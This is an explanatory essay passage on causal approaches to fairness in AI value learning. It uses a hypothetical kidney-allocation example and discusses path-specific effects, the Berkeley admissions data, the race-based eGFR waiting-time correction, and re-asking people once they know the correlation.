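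Life expectancy raises a different difficulty, because the patients with A = 1 really can expect fewer years. Supporters of the method can say that people agreed to count those years and gave them a weight of 0.10. If poor medical care caused the difference, a critic can reply that people never agreed to count years lost in that way. The fitted weights can't settle this disagreement, because they would be the same whether the four missing years came from poor care, inherited disease or smoking.

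## Allowing some causal routes and blocking others

The methods so far handle patients with A = 1 the same way, whatever lowered their life expectancy by four years. On another view, the cause should determine what the value learner does. An attribute can influence a factor through several causal routes, and people may accept some of them and reject others. The learner should then keep the influence that comes through acceptable routes and remove the rest. Counterfactual fairness is the extreme case, because it blocks every route.

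Suppose an inherited kidney disease is more common among patients with A = 1 and accounts for 1 of the 4 years. People accept this as an ordinary medical difference. The other 3 years arise because doctors refer these patients to a kidney specialist later, and people don't think a late referral should keep anyone from getting a kidney. The gap of 0.90 in people's choices then divides as follows.

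| Route from group membership to the choice | Share of the gap | People's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 | Reject |
| Through late referral, which shortens life expectancy | 0.30 | Reject |
| Through inherited disease, which shortens life expectancy | 0.10 | Accept |

Blocking the direct route and the referral route leaves a gap of 0.10. If 100 patients from each group compete for 100 kidneys, patients with A = 0 get 55 and patients with A = 1 get 45. The split was 69 to 31 when life expectancy kept the weight people gave it, and 50 to 50 after residualizing. The recipients' total expected survival is about 1,337 years, roughly midway between the totals for those two rules.

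### Drawing and labeling the routes

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. A route, or path, is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. Each variable also has an equation that computes it from its causes. Let R be the number of years before a patient sees a specialist. For the kidney patients, we can write

R = 1 + 2A + U₁

E = 13.5 − A − 1.5R + U₂

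U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects referral and survival, and both average zero. Patients with A = 0 wait 1 year for a referral on average, patients with A = 1 wait 3 years, and each year of delay reduces life expectancy by 1.5 years. The term −A is the year lost to inherited disease. The averages for E are still 12 and 8.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of variable in such a graph. A resolving variable is one that the attribute affects in a way people accept as nondiscriminatory. A proxy variable, in their narrower sense, is one that the attribute affects and that people think should not influence the decision.

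A skeptic suspects every route from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, while on the benevolent viewpoint every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy variable. The choice between these defaults matters whenever nobody has labeled a route, because the skeptic would suspect that route and someone with the benevolent viewpoint would accept it.

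In the kidney example, both labels fall on one route. People said life expectancy should count, which makes it a resolving variable. The skeptic then has no objection to late referral, because its effect passes through life expectancy, and the gap stays at 0.40. But if people call referral delay a proxy, then under the benevolent viewpoint that same route is blocked. Labels on variables are too coarse here, so people would have to judge whole routes. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that judging every route is more thorough, but they consider it tedious and expect their two labels to cover most situations.

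### Admissions at Berkeley

The standard example of a disputed route is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 44 percent of the 8,442 men who applied got in, but only 35 percent of the 4,321 women. Most departments showed no such pattern.

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, from the University of Pennsylvania, gives figures for the six largest departments that show how this can happen. Together, the departments admitted 45 percent of men and 30 percent of women. Two of them admitted more than 60 percent of applicants of each sex, and about half of the men applied to those two, compared with 7 percent of the women. If women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as men, and each department had kept its admission rate for women, about 51 percent of the women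 would have been admitted.

Sex therefore affected admission by two routes. The direct route, from sex to the decision, slightly favored women in these departments, while the route through choice of department lowered their admission rate by about 21 percentage points. Anyone who treats department as a resolving variable will conclude that Berkeley did not discriminate against women.

Many writers on causal fairness draw that conclusion. Chiappa and Gillam (*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, 2018) call the effect of gender through department choice "not unfair." But the statisticians who first analyzed the data were less comfortable with it. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, 2018) point out that the original article described women as "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Applicants have some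 say over where they apply, but outside influences also affect their choices.

The dispute is partly about whose conduct is being judged. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) says the department route could be fair or unfair, and suggests it might be fair with respect to the college. An admissions committee that treats men and women alike hasn't wronged the women who applied to crowded departments, even if their schools and families have. But a university also decides how many places each field gets, so it may share some of the blame.

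Even the factual question remains unsettled, because an unrecorded factor, such as earlier training in mathematics, may have affected both where people applied and whether they got in. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) finds no earlier work that definitively answers whether admissions at Berkeley were fair when such hidden causes are possible.

### Removing the influence of one route

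A path-specific effect is the part of an attribute's effect that travels along chosen routes. To find it, we change the attribute along those routes only, leave it at its old value along all others, and see how much the result changes. In a linear model, the effect along a single route is the product of the weights on its arrows. For the referral route it is 2 × (−1.5) × 0.10 = −0.30.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along causal routes that people disallow. They quote a US appeals court, which asked in 1996 whether an employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same." That question covers only the direct route from race to the decision, but other cases also involve indirect routes. They argue that a construction firm may reasonably use a strength test on which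 men do better, but should not penalize women for having children.

Their method looks for the model that fits the data best among those whose disallowed effect is close to zero:

maximize fit to the data, subject to lower limit ≤ disallowed effect ≤ upper limit

One test of this approach used data on Florida defendants assessed with COMPAS. The constraint let race affect predictions through prior convictions but not directly. Predictions of reoffending were right 67.8 percent of the time without the constraint, 66.4 percent with it, and 64.0 percent when race was left out.

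However, Nabi and Shpitser note that in a linear regression, requiring the direct effect to be exactly zero is the same as dropping the attribute. For the kidney patients, this brings back the blind model, in which part of the penalty acts through life expectancy.

Chiappa and Gillam avoid this by fitting the model without constraints and correcting the person's data afterward. Their standard is path-specific counterfactual fairness. Let π be the set of routes people reject. A prediction Ŷ meets the standard if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

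P(Ŷ with A set to a′ along π and to a elsewhere = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a)

If π contains every route, this is counterfactual fairness. In practice, the method treats one value of the attribute as the baseline, here A = 0. Suppose the patient with A = 1 and 9 expected years waited 3 years for a referral.

1. Recover the background terms from the patient's records. From 3 = 1 + 2 + U₁ we get U₁ = 0, and from 9 = 13.5 − 1 − 4.5 + U₂ we get U₂ = 1.
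2. Set A to 0 on the rejected arrows, which run from A to referral and from A to the choice. Leave it at 1 on the arrow that represents inherited disease.
3. Recompute everything downstream. Referral now takes 1 year, and life expectancy becomes 13.5 − 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 12 years.

The patient with 9 expected years has a corrected score of 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 and ranks above the patient with A = 0 and 11 years, who scores 1.1. Residualizing gives the same order. However, a patient with A = 0 and 12.5 years would score 1.25 and rank above both, whereas residualizing would rank that patient below the one with 9 years.

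The correction adds 3 years for everyone with A = 1, including patients who suffered no delay. If a patient with A = 1 saw a specialist after one year, the equations imply that with A = 0 the referral would have come after minus one year, which is impossible. A patient with A = 0 who waited 3 years gets no correction.

Kilbertus and colleagues have a different correction for proxies, which cancels the whole effect of the delay instead of the group's share of it. Here it gives

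score = 0.10 × (E + 1.5R)

Patients get back 1.5 years for each year they actually waited, regardless of their group. The average gap is again 0.10. Chiappa and Gillam object that canceling a variable entirely discards acceptable information. In this example, canceling the delay follows people's wishes better if they think nobody should lose a kidney because of late referral, but Chiappa and Gillam's correction does if they object only to the difference between the groups.

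Either way, the researcher needs to know how much a delay shortens life expectancy. Regressing life expectancy on delay alone would overestimate this, because patients with A = 1 have both longer delays and more inherited disease. If delays have a standard deviation of 1 year within each group, the estimate is 1.75 years of life lost per year of delay instead of the true 1.5.

Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on Berkeley data that they had altered to favor men. It was 67.1 percent accurate, close to their target of 67.9 percent, which was the accuracy of a model that used only department. A model that also used the direct effect of sex was 71.6 percent accurate. On US income data, where they blocked the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status, their corrected predictions were about 80 percent accurate after 8,000 training steps. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint gave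 72 percent accuracy on the same task, partly because it averages over everything downstream of sex on a blocked route and so loses information specific to each person. But further training of Chiappa and Gillam's model, meant to remove more of the dependence on sex, eventually made its corrected predictions no better than a trivial classifier's.

### The transplant network's correction

The US transplant network corrected real patients' data in this way when it restored the waiting time that Black patients had lost because of race-based formulas. Doctors estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. Before 2021, lab reports typically gave one estimate for Black patients and another for everyone else, according to a doctor at the American Kidney Fund in HCPLive's *Rewriting race-based eGFR equation changed kidney transplant access*. Studies had found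 higher creatinine levels in Black people, so the formulas gave them higher estimates of kidney function for the same blood test result.

Every kidney program had to look for Black candidates whose waiting time start date came from a formula that included race. Under the process described in *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, from UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the transplant network, programs had to recalculate these candidates' kidney function without race and apply for an earlier date for anyone who should have qualified sooner. Those candidates then received the waiting time that a race-neutral formula would have given them, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Programs had until January 3, 2024, to finish (UNOS, *Implementation notice*, 2023).

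This path-specific correction removes the race term from one formula and changes the starting date accordingly, but leaves the patient's blood test as it was. Waiting time still counts, and any effect of race on it by other routes remains. The correction has to use race to find the people affected, which a strict process reading would forbid, but it does so to undo an earlier use of race.

*OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants*, Particle.news' summary of the study that linked the policy to more transplants, reports that fewer than a third of eligible Black candidates obtained a modification. It also mentions late diagnoses and some centers' difficulty retrieving old lab results. A patient whose disease went undiagnosed for years has no early blood test to recalculate, so one unfair causal route can make it harder to correct another.

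The network also had a written formula, which anyone with the lab result could run again without race. A value learner will often have no such formula. For example, none exists for calculating how much sooner a doctor would have referred a patient who belonged to another group.

### When the data cannot separate the routes

Researchers usually have to estimate the strength of each route, and sometimes no amount of observed data is enough. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after people have chosen the resolving variables, researchers generally cannot tell from observed data alone whether the most accurate predictor still carries an unresolved effect of the attribute. Their proof constructs two causal graphs that produce the same data, although the predictor carries such an effect in only one of them.

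A hidden common cause is the most familiar obstacle. Suppose polluted neighborhoods have few clinics and pollution also makes their residents sicker. A model that lacks pollution data will attribute some of the damage from pollution to late referral, and will add back too many years.

Another obstacle can arise even when nothing is hidden. Late referral shortens life expectancy, but it may also leave patients sicker now and so make their need more urgent. Suppose people reject the first effect and accept the second. To block one and keep the other, we must imagine that the same patient had a short delay for life expectancy and a long one for urgency, but no patient's record contains both. Causal researchers call referral a "recanting witness" here, and Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, show that an effect along selected routes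 can be computed from data only if there is no recanting witness. A fully specified linear model would still produce an estimate, but only by assuming what would happen under that combination of delays.

When the exact effect can't be calculated, a researcher may still be able to calculate a range. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) do this in *PC-Fairness* for variables with a limited number of values. If a cause and its effect each have two values, the effect can respond in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the cause, or the opposite. They consider every mixture of these responses that fits the data and report the smallest and largest effects. Their method allows for hidden causes, but someone still has to supply the causal graph.

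Nabi and Shpitser also suggest measuring the hidden cause, or blocking a larger set of routes whose combined effect can be estimated. The second option works only if the extra routes have effects in the same direction as the unfair one, since opposite effects might cancel it out and hide it. Nabi and Shpitser reject removing arrows from the causal diagram until the calculation becomes possible, which they call "redefining success." In a field such as recidivism prediction, they would rather have no correction today than one that preserves discrimination.

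### Newer methods

Recent work has made path-specific corrections more accurate and extended them to new kinds of data. Nabi and Benkeser derive a formula for the most accurate predictions that have no disallowed effect on average. When accuracy means a small squared error, it is

fair prediction = original prediction − effect × D / (variance of D)

The effect is the total along the disallowed routes, and D measures how much that effect would change if the prediction for a given kind of person changed. If we disallowed every route for the kidney patients, D would be 2 where A = 1 and −2 where A = 0, and its variance would be 4. The formula would add 0.45 to every score where A = 1 and subtract 0.45 where A = 0. This is more accurate overall than raising only the scores where A = 1 by 0.90.

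When the groups differ in other background characteristics, the formula makes its largest changes for people whose characteristics are unusual for their group. This is efficient because errors about rare people add little to the average error, but it is harder to defend to those people. Two patients who lost the same number of years to late referral could receive different corrections because one has a less common profile.

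Medical images are difficult for the older methods because no one can write an equation for every pixel. Tian, He and colleagues (2024), in *SPARC*, replace the equations with a simpler condition, that among patients with the same diagnosis the image should contain no information about the sensitive attribute. They enforce this condition with two competing networks, as in fair representation learning, and prove that meeting it removes the direct effect but leaves any effect of the attribute on the diagnosis itself.

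That works if the diagnosis is trustworthy. In a value learner, people's judgments take the place of the diagnosis, and they already include the half-point penalty on A. A method that allows every effect passing through those judgments would allow the penalty too.

### What causally fair policies cost

Even with a correct graph, causal rules can lead to decisions that few people would choose. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that path-specific fairness almost always produces a strongly Pareto dominated policy. This means that some other policy gives out the same number of places and is better by the standards of every decision-maker in a large class. "Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but a distribution chosen at random would practically never be one.

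A simulation of 100,000 college applicants, some from a racial group with fewer educational opportunities, illustrates the result. The rule blocked the route by which race affects test scores through educational opportunity. The best policy under this rule admitted everybody with the same probability, regardless of preparation. Other policies produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

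Fairness requires the chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted to equal the average chance of the people this applicant might have been in the other group. If the applicant could have had any test score there, the average covers the whole group, and it can equal the highest chance only if everyone in the group has that chance. By the same reasoning in the other direction, everyone in the applicant's own group must have that chance too, which makes admission a lottery.

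The kidney example avoids this problem because its equations subtract exactly 3 years for everybody with A = 1, so cutoffs of 11.5 years where A = 0 and 8.5 where A = 1 are path-specifically fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect real effects to vary from person to person. If late referral took different numbers of years from different patients, and nobody knew how many each had lost, the same rule could require equal chances for patients with very different life expectancies.

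The proof that these policies are dominated assumes that decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank people within each group, differ only in how much they value diversity, and judge a policy solely by its results. Someone who objects to a patient missing out on a kidney because of late referral, whatever the totals, doesn't fit these assumptions. Neither do most of the people in the UK ventilator survey, who thought minority race should count neither for nor against a patient. The better policies give group membership a value of its own, which these people reject. The theorem therefore shows what can be lost by blocking a route, but it doesn't show that people who want to block it are mistaken.

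### Whether race is a cause

All of these methods draw an arrow from race or sex to something else, which some critics think is a mistake. A causal graph assumes modularity, which means that we can change one variable while the mechanisms behind the others keep working as before. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex can be separated this way, because they think social relations and meanings make up the category itself. If poorer access to doctors is part of what it is to belong to a racial group in a given society, late referral isn't an effect of race, and we can't change race while everything else stays the same.

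*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes an alternative, a constitutive model, which maps the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a group. Proponents of this model think any debate about fairness needs openly stated assumptions, but they want a model of what the category is before anyone argues about when acting on it is wrong.

One reply is to change something more specific than race, such as the name on a job application. Kusner and colleagues share this reply, and Kilbertus and colleagues recommend it because an intervention on race is hard even to conceive of. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that changing the name changes how a decision-maker perceives the applicant's race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead uses backtracking counterfactuals, which don't require modularity. They leave the causal laws intact and trace a change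 back to the earlier circumstances that would have had to be different.

The first reply is convincing for the direct route. A survey researcher who assigns invented patients to groups can change the group label and keep the rest of the profile fixed. The race term in the old kidney formula was just as easy to change. For late referral, the objection counts against Chiappa and Gillam's correction, which requires knowing when a patient would have seen a specialist if they had belonged to another group. The objection is weaker against canceling the delay, which requires only the claim that late referral shortens lives, and hardly anyone doubts that a delay can be a cause.

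### Who labels the routes

A causal graph doesn't show which routes are acceptable, so someone has to decide. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) leaves the decision to modelers and stakeholders, who deliberately judge each variable. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) leaves it to context and background ethical considerations.

In experiments, the researchers usually choose which causal routes count as fair. Nabi and Shpitser assumed "for illustration" that using prior convictions is fair, while Johndrow and Lum wanted to remove racial information from arrest records because policing had shaped those records. A model that relies heavily on criminal records passes or fails depending on whether that route is labeled fair. A value learner that took such labels from its designers would learn the designers' values.

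Some evidence suggests that people can supply labels themselves. The interviewees who wanted to exclude criminal record from kidney decisions because of systemic bias were objecting, unprompted, to a causal route. The transplant network, OPTN, invited public comment before it banned race-based formulas, and it reports that the proposal had widespread support. But people who comment on transplant policy are not a random sample of the public, and they were judging one well-documented formula.

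Researchers could ask about causal routes directly by varying the reason for a patient's short life expectancy. Respondents might choose between two patients who each have 9 expected years, one because of an inherited disease and the other because of late referral. If respondents favor the second patient, the researchers can raise the first patient's life expectancy until respondents are indifferent. The increase measures how many of the years lost to late referral respondents would credit to the second patient.

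Respondents can't be expected to know how many years each route took, and in the survey about COMPAS they disagreed even about whether group membership causes a given feature. That information has to come from medical data. Few people will have thought about referral delays, so researchers would have to explain the problem before asking respondents what to do about it.

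## Showing people the correlation and asking again

People who accept life expectancy as a factor and reject race may not know how closely the two are related. On the fifth view, a value learner should show them the correlation and its effects, ask again, and follow their new, informed answer. It shouldn't infer from their old answers which instruction they would give up, because they never faced that choice.

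Under the other four views, the designer settles the conflict on people's behalf. A designer who keeps life expectancy at a weight of 0.10 assumes people would accept the remaining gap between the two groups of kidney patients, while one who residualizes assumes they wouldn't, and each is probably right about some people.

The second question is only about the 0.40 gap that remains when life expectancy has the weight people gave it, because neither reading of the disavowal supports the extra weight that omitted-variable bias adds.

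### Ideal observers

The idea that informed judgments deserve more trust has a long history in moral philosophy. Roderick Firth gave it a well-known form in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951), where he proposed, roughly, that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows all the nonmoral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake in the matter or strong emotion about it, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person.

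Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the weaker claim that the observer's disapproval is only evidence that an act is wrong. They also suggest a way to approximate such an observer by experiment. Researchers would give different participants no information about a subject, some, a moderate amount or a lot, then measure how much their judgments differ. If people change their judgment after learning a fact they consider relevant, the later judgment is better, or at least closer to their real values.

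A respondent may also learn that life expectancy correlates with race, think about it, and decide that the correlation is irrelevant and the kidney should still go to whoever will live longest. That reaction is informed too, and it supports the process reading.

Firth's observer has to be impartial as well as informed, and information alone doesn't make anyone impartial. Respondents who learn that a rule would move 19 kidneys from their own group to the other may oppose it just for that reason. Researchers could hide which group is which, but they would then have to leave out history that some respondents consider relevant.

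### The Marshall hypothesis

In *Furman v. Georgia*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, Thurgood Marshall predicted how informed people would react to the penalty. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt divide his prediction into two testable propositions, that Americans know almost nothing about capital punishment and that fully informed people would find it, in Marshall's words, "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable." But Marshall did not expect information to change the minds of people who support the penalty as retribution.

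Vidmar and Sarat (1976) describe an early test in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, for which they interviewed 181 randomly selected adults in Amherst, Massachusetts. Support for the death penalty fell after participants received information about it, especially about its practical effects. But the drop may not have been large enough to leave a majority opposed, as Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991) point out in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore go too far when they write that the study confirmed Marshall's hypothesis. Bohm, Clark and Aveni's own results gave the hypothesis qualified support. As Marshall had expected, knowledge had little effect on people who favored the penalty as retribution.

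Other results are less favorable. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, had students listen to a lecture that presented facts either for or against the death penalty. Support rose in both groups, mainly because students who had opposed the penalty became more favorable to it. One lecture is unlikely to make anyone fully informed, but Bohm's later research found that even after semester-long courses, opinions tended to drift back over the following years.

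A value learner can ask for informed reactions without sharing Marshall's confidence about what they will be. If people later drift back to their earlier answer, the learner needs to know why. It should favor the informed answer if they have forgotten the facts, and the newer one if they remember the facts and have thought again.

### Reflective equilibrium

Someone who learns that two instructions conflict still needs a way to resolve the conflict. John Rawls described one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases, and revise whichever seems less secure until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In its wider form, people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

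A respondent might think that years of life should count and race should not, and would give a kidney to the patient with 11 expected years over the patient with 9. The respondent then learns that late referral to a specialist shortened the second patient's life expectancy by three years. To restore consistency, the respondent could stand by the choice and accept the racial gap, or narrow the principle so that years lost to late referral no longer count against a patient. The original questionnaire did not offer that narrower principle.

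Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed did revise their views in this way, changing their minds about whether a feature was relevant while they explained their reasons. Two of them did so about dependents. Another had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients began to treat those hours as a stand-in for quality of life. A learner that had only that participant's first answer would have left work hours out.

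### What the second question should contain

A respondent needs to know how strong the correlation is, but few people can interpret a correlation of −0.45. It is clearer to say that if we pick one kidney patient from each group at random, the patient with A = 0 will have the longer life expectancy 76 percent of the time. Researchers should also explain what causes the correlation, as far as anyone knows. Here, late referral accounts for three years of the four-year gap in life expectancy, and inherited disease accounts for one. If researchers are unsure of this split, they should say so.

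Respondents also need to see what each rule would do. Suppose again that 100 patients from each group compete for 100 kidneys. The rules differ in how many years they add to the life expectancy of each patient with A = 1 before ranking everyone.

| Years added where A = 1 | Kidneys for patients with A = 0 | Kidneys for patients with A = 1 | Recipients' total expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 31 | 1,358 years |
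| 2 (half the difference) | 60 | 40 | 1,349 years |
| 3 (the effect of late referral) | 55 | 45 | 1,337 years |
| 4 (the whole difference) | 50 | 50 | 1,319 years |

Someone who saw only the first and last rows might choose between them without realizing a compromise was possible. Totals also don't show who loses, so the question should include a pair of patients whose order changes, such as the ones with 11 and 9 years. Respondents should also be able to say they can't decide. Six of the 20 interviewees were uncertain about their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients.

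### A case, a policy or a program

People can give different answers about the same facts depending on whether researchers ask which patient should get a kidney, which rule a hospital should follow, or how engineers should program a machine. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested for such a difference with 1,002 US adults and a story about a runaway mine train. The train will crash and kill the four miners on board unless it switches to a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each participant judged one of four versions.

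| Whose decision participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that company engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The overall differences were statistically significant, but several of the comparisons between two versions were not. The clearest difference was that support for programming the robot to divert the train was 13.4 percentage points lower than support for the robot doing so when the story didn't mention engineers (p = 0.001). Support was also 7.8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.058). "Permissible" and "should" also drew different answers, since 89 people said that diverting the train was impermissible but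 should happen anyway.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, and some people may accept the exception but not the policy. Others may object to a machine making such a decision at all. The experiment can't show which is right. It also didn't specify whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data, as they would a value learner, and people may judge the two differently.

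A value learner applies the same answer to many patients, so asking people about a policy or a program comes closest to what they are deciding. But respondents may not foresee how a policy would affect individuals, so researchers should also show them particular cases. If someone supports a rule but rejects its choice between the patients with 11 and 9 years, the researchers can point out the conflict and ask which answer to change. They should ask separately whether a machine should be involved, so that they don't mistake an objection to machines for an objection to one of the rules.

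Keswani and colleagues had a related problem in their interviews. When asked how they had made their decisions, many participants confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

### When to ask

Asking takes time and money. Suppose a learner gives the process reading a probability of 0.6 and the outcome reading 0.4. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, its best guess is the process reading, which will be wrong with probability 0.4. Let L be the loss from a wrong guess and c the cost of the question. If the answer would settle the matter, the learner should ask when

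0.4 × L > c

In the kidney example, a wrong guess sends 19 of every 100 kidneys to the wrong patients, so guessing misdirects 7.6 of every 100 on average. A survey costs about the same whether its results apply to 100 kidneys or 10,000. A transplant network setting a rule that will last for years should therefore almost always ask people, but a surgeon with a few minutes to choose a recipient doesn't have time to.

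One mistake may be worse than the other. Suppose wrongly following the process reading loses 3 units of value, and wrongly following the outcome reading loses 1. The expected loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units from following the process reading and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units from following the outcome reading. The learner should therefore follow the outcome reading for now, although it is less likely to be correct. Asking is then worth up to 0.6 units.

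Answers also don't always settle the matter. If the two mistakes are equally bad and an answer identifies the right reading with probability q, the value of asking falls from 0.4L to (q − 0.6)L. Asking is worth 0.3L if answers are right 90 percent of the time, but nothing if they are right only 60 percent of the time, because the learner does just as well by keeping its first guess.

Some comparisons reveal more than others, and Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, discuss methods that choose each one for how much it is likely to reveal. For the kidney patients, comparing two people from the same group can't distinguish the readings, because the one with the longer life expectancy ranks higher under both. Comparing a patient with A = 0 and 11 years with a patient with A = 1 and 6 years doesn't help either, since the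 first patient ranks higher even after residualizing. The readings give different rankings only when the patient with A = 0 has the longer life expectancy by less than four years. Even then, someone might choose the patient with fewer years for an unrelated reason, so it is worth asking why.

### While no answer has come

Kidneys can't be stored for as long as a survey takes, but most of the allocation doesn't depend on the survey's result. Whether the learner counts life expectancy as it is or residualizes it, 81 of the 100 kidneys go to the same people. The other 19 go to different patients under each rule, so the choice affects 38 patients. Half have A = 0 and a life expectancy between 10 and 12 years, and half have A = 1 and a life expectancy between 8 and 10.

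For those 19 kidneys, the learner could follow whichever reading has the smaller expected loss. If the losses are about equal or nobody can estimate them, a lottery among the 38 patients would give each group about half of the disputed kidneys. The learner could also show the doctor what each reading recommends. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the doctor to make the final decision anyway, and 17 of the 20 interviewees wanted AI used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

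### When informed people disagree

A probability of 0.6 can mean that the learner is unsure what one person thinks, or that 60 percent of people hold the process reading. Asking a second question can remove the uncertainty about one person, but when people disagree, it may only show more precisely how many hold each reading.

A learner that advises a single doctor can follow that doctor's informed reaction, but a public policy has to combine many people's reactions. Since the rules in the table differ only in how many years they add, researchers could ask each respondent for a number and use the median. Suppose 40 percent of people want to add no years, 15 percent want to add 2, and 45 percent want to add 3 or 4. The median is 2, and the rule that adds 2 years gives 60 kidneys to patients with A = 0 and 40 to patients with A = 1. If people like a rule less the further it is from their own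 choice, no other number would beat the median in a majority vote.

A vote still doesn't address the objections of a minority that considers the result unjust. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discusses a question and tries to agree on a policy. Members can hear from the people a rule would disadvantage, which a survey usually doesn't allow. An assembly costs much more per participant than a survey, so it makes most sense for rules that will affect many patients.

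### Answers that change between sessions

People's answers aren't always stable, which may make asking again seem pointless. Boerstler and colleagues reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that participants changed their answers to controversial kidney scenarios about 10 to 18 percent of the time. Each of their studies had fewer than 50 participants. *Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the test with 404 people, who saw six comparisons twice in each of three to five sessions. On average they changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when a comparison involved more tradeoffs. Answers to the second question about life expectancy and race may be among the less stable ones, because it involves a difficult tradeoff.

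If we treat a person's most frequent answer as the right one, a single answer would be right 80 to 94 percent of the time. By the formula above, asking would then still be worth between 0.20L and 0.34L, instead of 0.4L. The first answers are also unstable, so instability is no reason to prefer them.

It is harder to tell whether a change reflects reconsideration or noise. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, which could mean they had settled on what mattered or were tired. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and recommends collecting people's reasons as well.

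A value learner can also repeat the question. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) argues that repeated sampling is more likely to capture deeply held views. When its models received a measure of how consistent each participant was, accuracy rose from 91.53 to 91.74 percent in one test and fell from 86.98 to 86.32 percent in another.

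Those studies examined repeated choices, not the effect of showing people a correlation. To separate that effect from changes that happen when people are simply asked again, researchers can ask everyone twice and reveal the correlation to only half of them in between. If 15 percent of the uninformed half and 35 percent of the informed half change their answers, the information accounts for about 20 of those 35 percentage points.

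The interviewees who changed their minds while explaining themselves are a different case, because they had reasons for the change. Reflective equilibrium depends on revisions like theirs. It is hard to know when to stop, since people might think of another reason in another conversation. A practical rule is to stop when new facts and arguments no longer change many answers, or when another round is unlikely to be worth the effort.

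### Who words the question

Whoever writes the second question can influence the answer without saying anything false. Moving from the first rule in the table to the last increases the number of kidneys for patients with A = 1 by 61 percent and reduces total expected survival by 3 percent, or 39 years. It also means that 19 people who would have received kidneys under the first rule do not. A writer who favored equal outcomes could mention only the percentages, and an opponent could mention only the lost years and the 19 people.

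Describing the cause involves similar choices. "Late referral" sounds like an administrative problem, while "discrimination by doctors" assigns blame that the evidence may not support. Leaving out the cause can also sway answers, because respondents will guess at it.

Supporters of each rule could review the wording before participants see it, and researchers could randomly assign each participant one of several approved versions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that, once researchers understand how order and wording affect judgments, an AI could predict what people would decide after seeing every version. Researchers could also show people more than one version and let them reconsider. If the rule people prefer still depends on which version they saw first, they don't yet have a settled informed reaction, and the learner should keep treating the disputed kidneys as undecided.

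## How people react when shown the correlation

A value learner wouldn't need to ask people again if it could predict their answers. Experiments give some idea of how people react when they learn that a factor they accept is linked to race or income, or that a rule they support hurts a group. These experiments covered insurance, bail, hiring and college admissions, but not kidneys.

The participants also learned different kinds of facts. Some learned about a correlation, and others about its cause, about unequal outcomes, or about unequal errors. For the kidney patients, errors would be unequal if doctors underestimated life expectancy more often in one group than in the other. A person might not mind the correlation between life expectancy and group but still object to the late referrals that cause most of the gap.

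### When an accepted factor turns out to track race

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) came close to testing how people react to the correlation alone. They studied statistics that people refuse to use on moral grounds, even if accurate. In one experiment, 199 undergraduates read about an executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fires or break-ins damaged 10 percent of houses a year in three of the towns and less than 1 percent in the others. Some students read nothing about race. Others read that the high-risk towns were 85 percent Black and the low-risk towns 85 percent white. In a condition added later, the high-risk towns were 85 percent white.

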